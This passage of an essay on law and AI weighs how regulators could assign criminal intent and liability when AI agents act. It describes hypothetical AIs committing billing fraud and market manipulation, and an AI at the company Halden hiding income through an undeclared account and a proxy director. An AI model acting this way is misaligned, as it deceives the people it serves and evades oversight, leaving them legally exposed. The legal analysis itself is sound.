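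The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019 and later cancelled all debts based on averaging. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the Federal Court had found the scheme unlawful and that the scheme had more than 500,000 victims. The statement came from political opponents of the government that introduced the scheme, but the cancelled debts support its main point.

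The annual records were a reasonable basis for asking questions. Even if they were entirely accurate, it was a mistake to treat the mismatch as a debt before anyone had answered. A regulator should treat an engineer's estimate of Halden's computing needs with the same caution.

### Whose intent counts when an AI chose the act?

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea* or scienter. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) describes a struggling hospital that uses an AI to bill the government. The hospital's owners tell the AI to maximise income and obey the law. After some months, the AI starts to use false billing codes because it has inferred that the hospital needs more money. This would normally be fraud, but nobody at the hospital knows about it.

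In their other example, a firm's trading AI manipulates the market because its training material included an old version of the law that did not yet ban the technique. The firm may have been negligent, but the offence requires knowledge. Prosecutors cannot easily charge the firm, because a company's criminal liability usually depends on the intent of specific employees. Peterson and Nolette also doubt that anyone could establish an AI's intent, because its decision-making is largely opaque.

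That doubt is now somewhat less convincing, because recorded reasoning like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gives some evidence of what an AI took into account. But even perfect records would not solve the legal problem, because they would not show what the AI's owner knew.

Both hypothetical companies are also unusually innocent, because real owners often receive warnings. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts. Halden's neglectful owner might be merely careless if nobody had told him anything, but he would have a weak defence if a bank had asked him about the second account three times and he had deleted the messages.

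A hired director who helped with a crime without committing it himself can usually be convicted only with proof that he meant to help it succeed. Just Security compares two American cases. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements so that they would pass moderation, and juries convicted several of its officers. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. A director who signs routine documents looks more like FedEx, while one who tells the AI how to word its invoices so that the bank will not ask questions looks more like Backpage.

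Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely more on civil law, where proving negligence is often enough to establish liability. They also suggest that legislatures could require less proof of intent, or none. American law already makes company officers strictly liable for some minor food and drug offences. Extending strict liability to AI would make convictions easier, but it would also cover some people who could not have prevented the offence.

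### How a regulator could proceed at Halden

Suppose the undeclared account has been open for a year. Customers have paid in €600,000. Of that, €360,000 has gone to the second company and €24,000 to the director, leaving €216,000. The table sets out a staged response. The details of existing law vary by country, and the cap is hypothetical.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Must the regulator show that an AI did it? | Legal status |
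|---|---|---|---|
| Request for records | A discrepancy, and a reason to think the records would help explain it | No | Existing law |
| Temporary freeze | Grounds for suspicion, and a risk that the money will disappear | No | Existing law for money and property; a freeze on an AI's computing is a proposal |
| Tax assessment | Income above the declared amount, after checks for innocent sources | No | Existing law |
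| Penalty | Carelessness or dishonesty by a person or company; for a crime, proof beyond reasonable doubt | Only if it affects what the person knew or could control | Existing law for people and companies; penalties for AIs are a proposal |
| Confiscation above a cap | Control by a particular AI, and the total value of its holdings | Yes | Proposal |

The first request should cover the bank statements, the cloud contract, the translation system's instructions and its job logs. Investigators should ask the cloud provider to preserve its records before they contact the director, since he or the system could erase the originals. These steps do Halden little harm if it turns out that the company forgot some test servers.

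A freeze needs more justification because it could stop an honest company from paying its bills. An English court can freeze property alongside an unexplained wealth order if this is necessary to keep the property available for recovery. The authority can apply without warning the owner, and the freeze can last up to 186 days. Separate orders exist for cryptocurrency, but authorities seldom use them. According to Gherson's *How the SFO and HMRC use Crypto Wallet Freezing Orders*, HMRC sought fewer than five in 2025–26.

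This tax assessment assumes a rate of 25 per cent and ignores the director's fee. Halden has already deducted its cloud bill from its declared profits. If the €360,000 paid abroad was disguised profit, Halden owes €150,000 in tax on €600,000. If the second company provided real services, Halden owes €60,000 on €240,000. The investigators therefore need to find out what the second company did, but the tax is the same whether or not an AI chose to pay it.

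The penalty depends on what the director knew and did. Messages in which he ordered the undeclared work would support a charge of deliberate evasion. Ignoring job lists for a year might support a civil penalty for carelessness. If he had no access to the account and believed he worked for an ordinary business, Halden would still owe the tax, but there would be little basis for punishing him.

The regulator would need the most evidence to confiscate money. Suppose the cap on an AI's holdings is €500,000, the first company holds €216,000 and the second holds €400,000. If one AI controls both companies, it has €616,000 and is €116,000 over the cap, but if different AIs control them, neither is over. The regulator would have to prove which AI controlled each company and that no human owner had a better claim to the money.

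A legislature could make this easier by borrowing the presumption used in unexplained wealth orders, so that unexplained property would count towards the cap unless someone proved otherwise. But the director might then have good reason to lie. If he were an evader, he would say the money was the AI's whenever the AI was below its cap, and if he were the AI's loyal proxy, he would claim it was his own. An AI would also need some way to contest his claim, such as the right to sue that Salib and Goldstein propose.

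### What each mistake would cost

If the director secretly owns the second company and the regulator blames the AI, he keeps €360,000. He may lose his translation system, but he can quickly replace it. Other evaders would notice that this defence worked, so the cost could grow well beyond the original case.

If the director is a hired proxy and the regulator blames him, he could go to prison for a scheme that he did not control and that paid him €24,000. The AI could hire a replacement for €2,000 a month.

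Authorities may be tempted to make the second mistake because a person is easier to find and charge. According to Just Security, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but found no basis for charging the company. Charging the driver was not necessarily unfair, since the driver had been watching a streaming device instead of supervising the car. Halden's hired director would have had no comparable ability to intervene.

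How sure a regulator should be depends on the harm from punishing someone who was not in control, *c*, relative to the harm from letting an evader escape, *e*. Punishment does less expected harm than inaction only if the probability that the person was in control is above *c* / (*c* + *e*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two harms are equal, as in most civil cases, and 90 per cent if wrongful punishment is nine times as harmful. A tax bill needs less certainty than a prison sentence because Halden can appeal a wrong bill and recover the money, which limits the harm.

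A legislature could also avoid part of this choice by requiring directors to disclose who or what gives them instructions. Halden's hired director could then be punished for hiding the AI even if he had no control over the business, because he could control whether he disclosed it. The proposed requirement would work only if he knew, or had good reason to suspect, that his employer was not a person.
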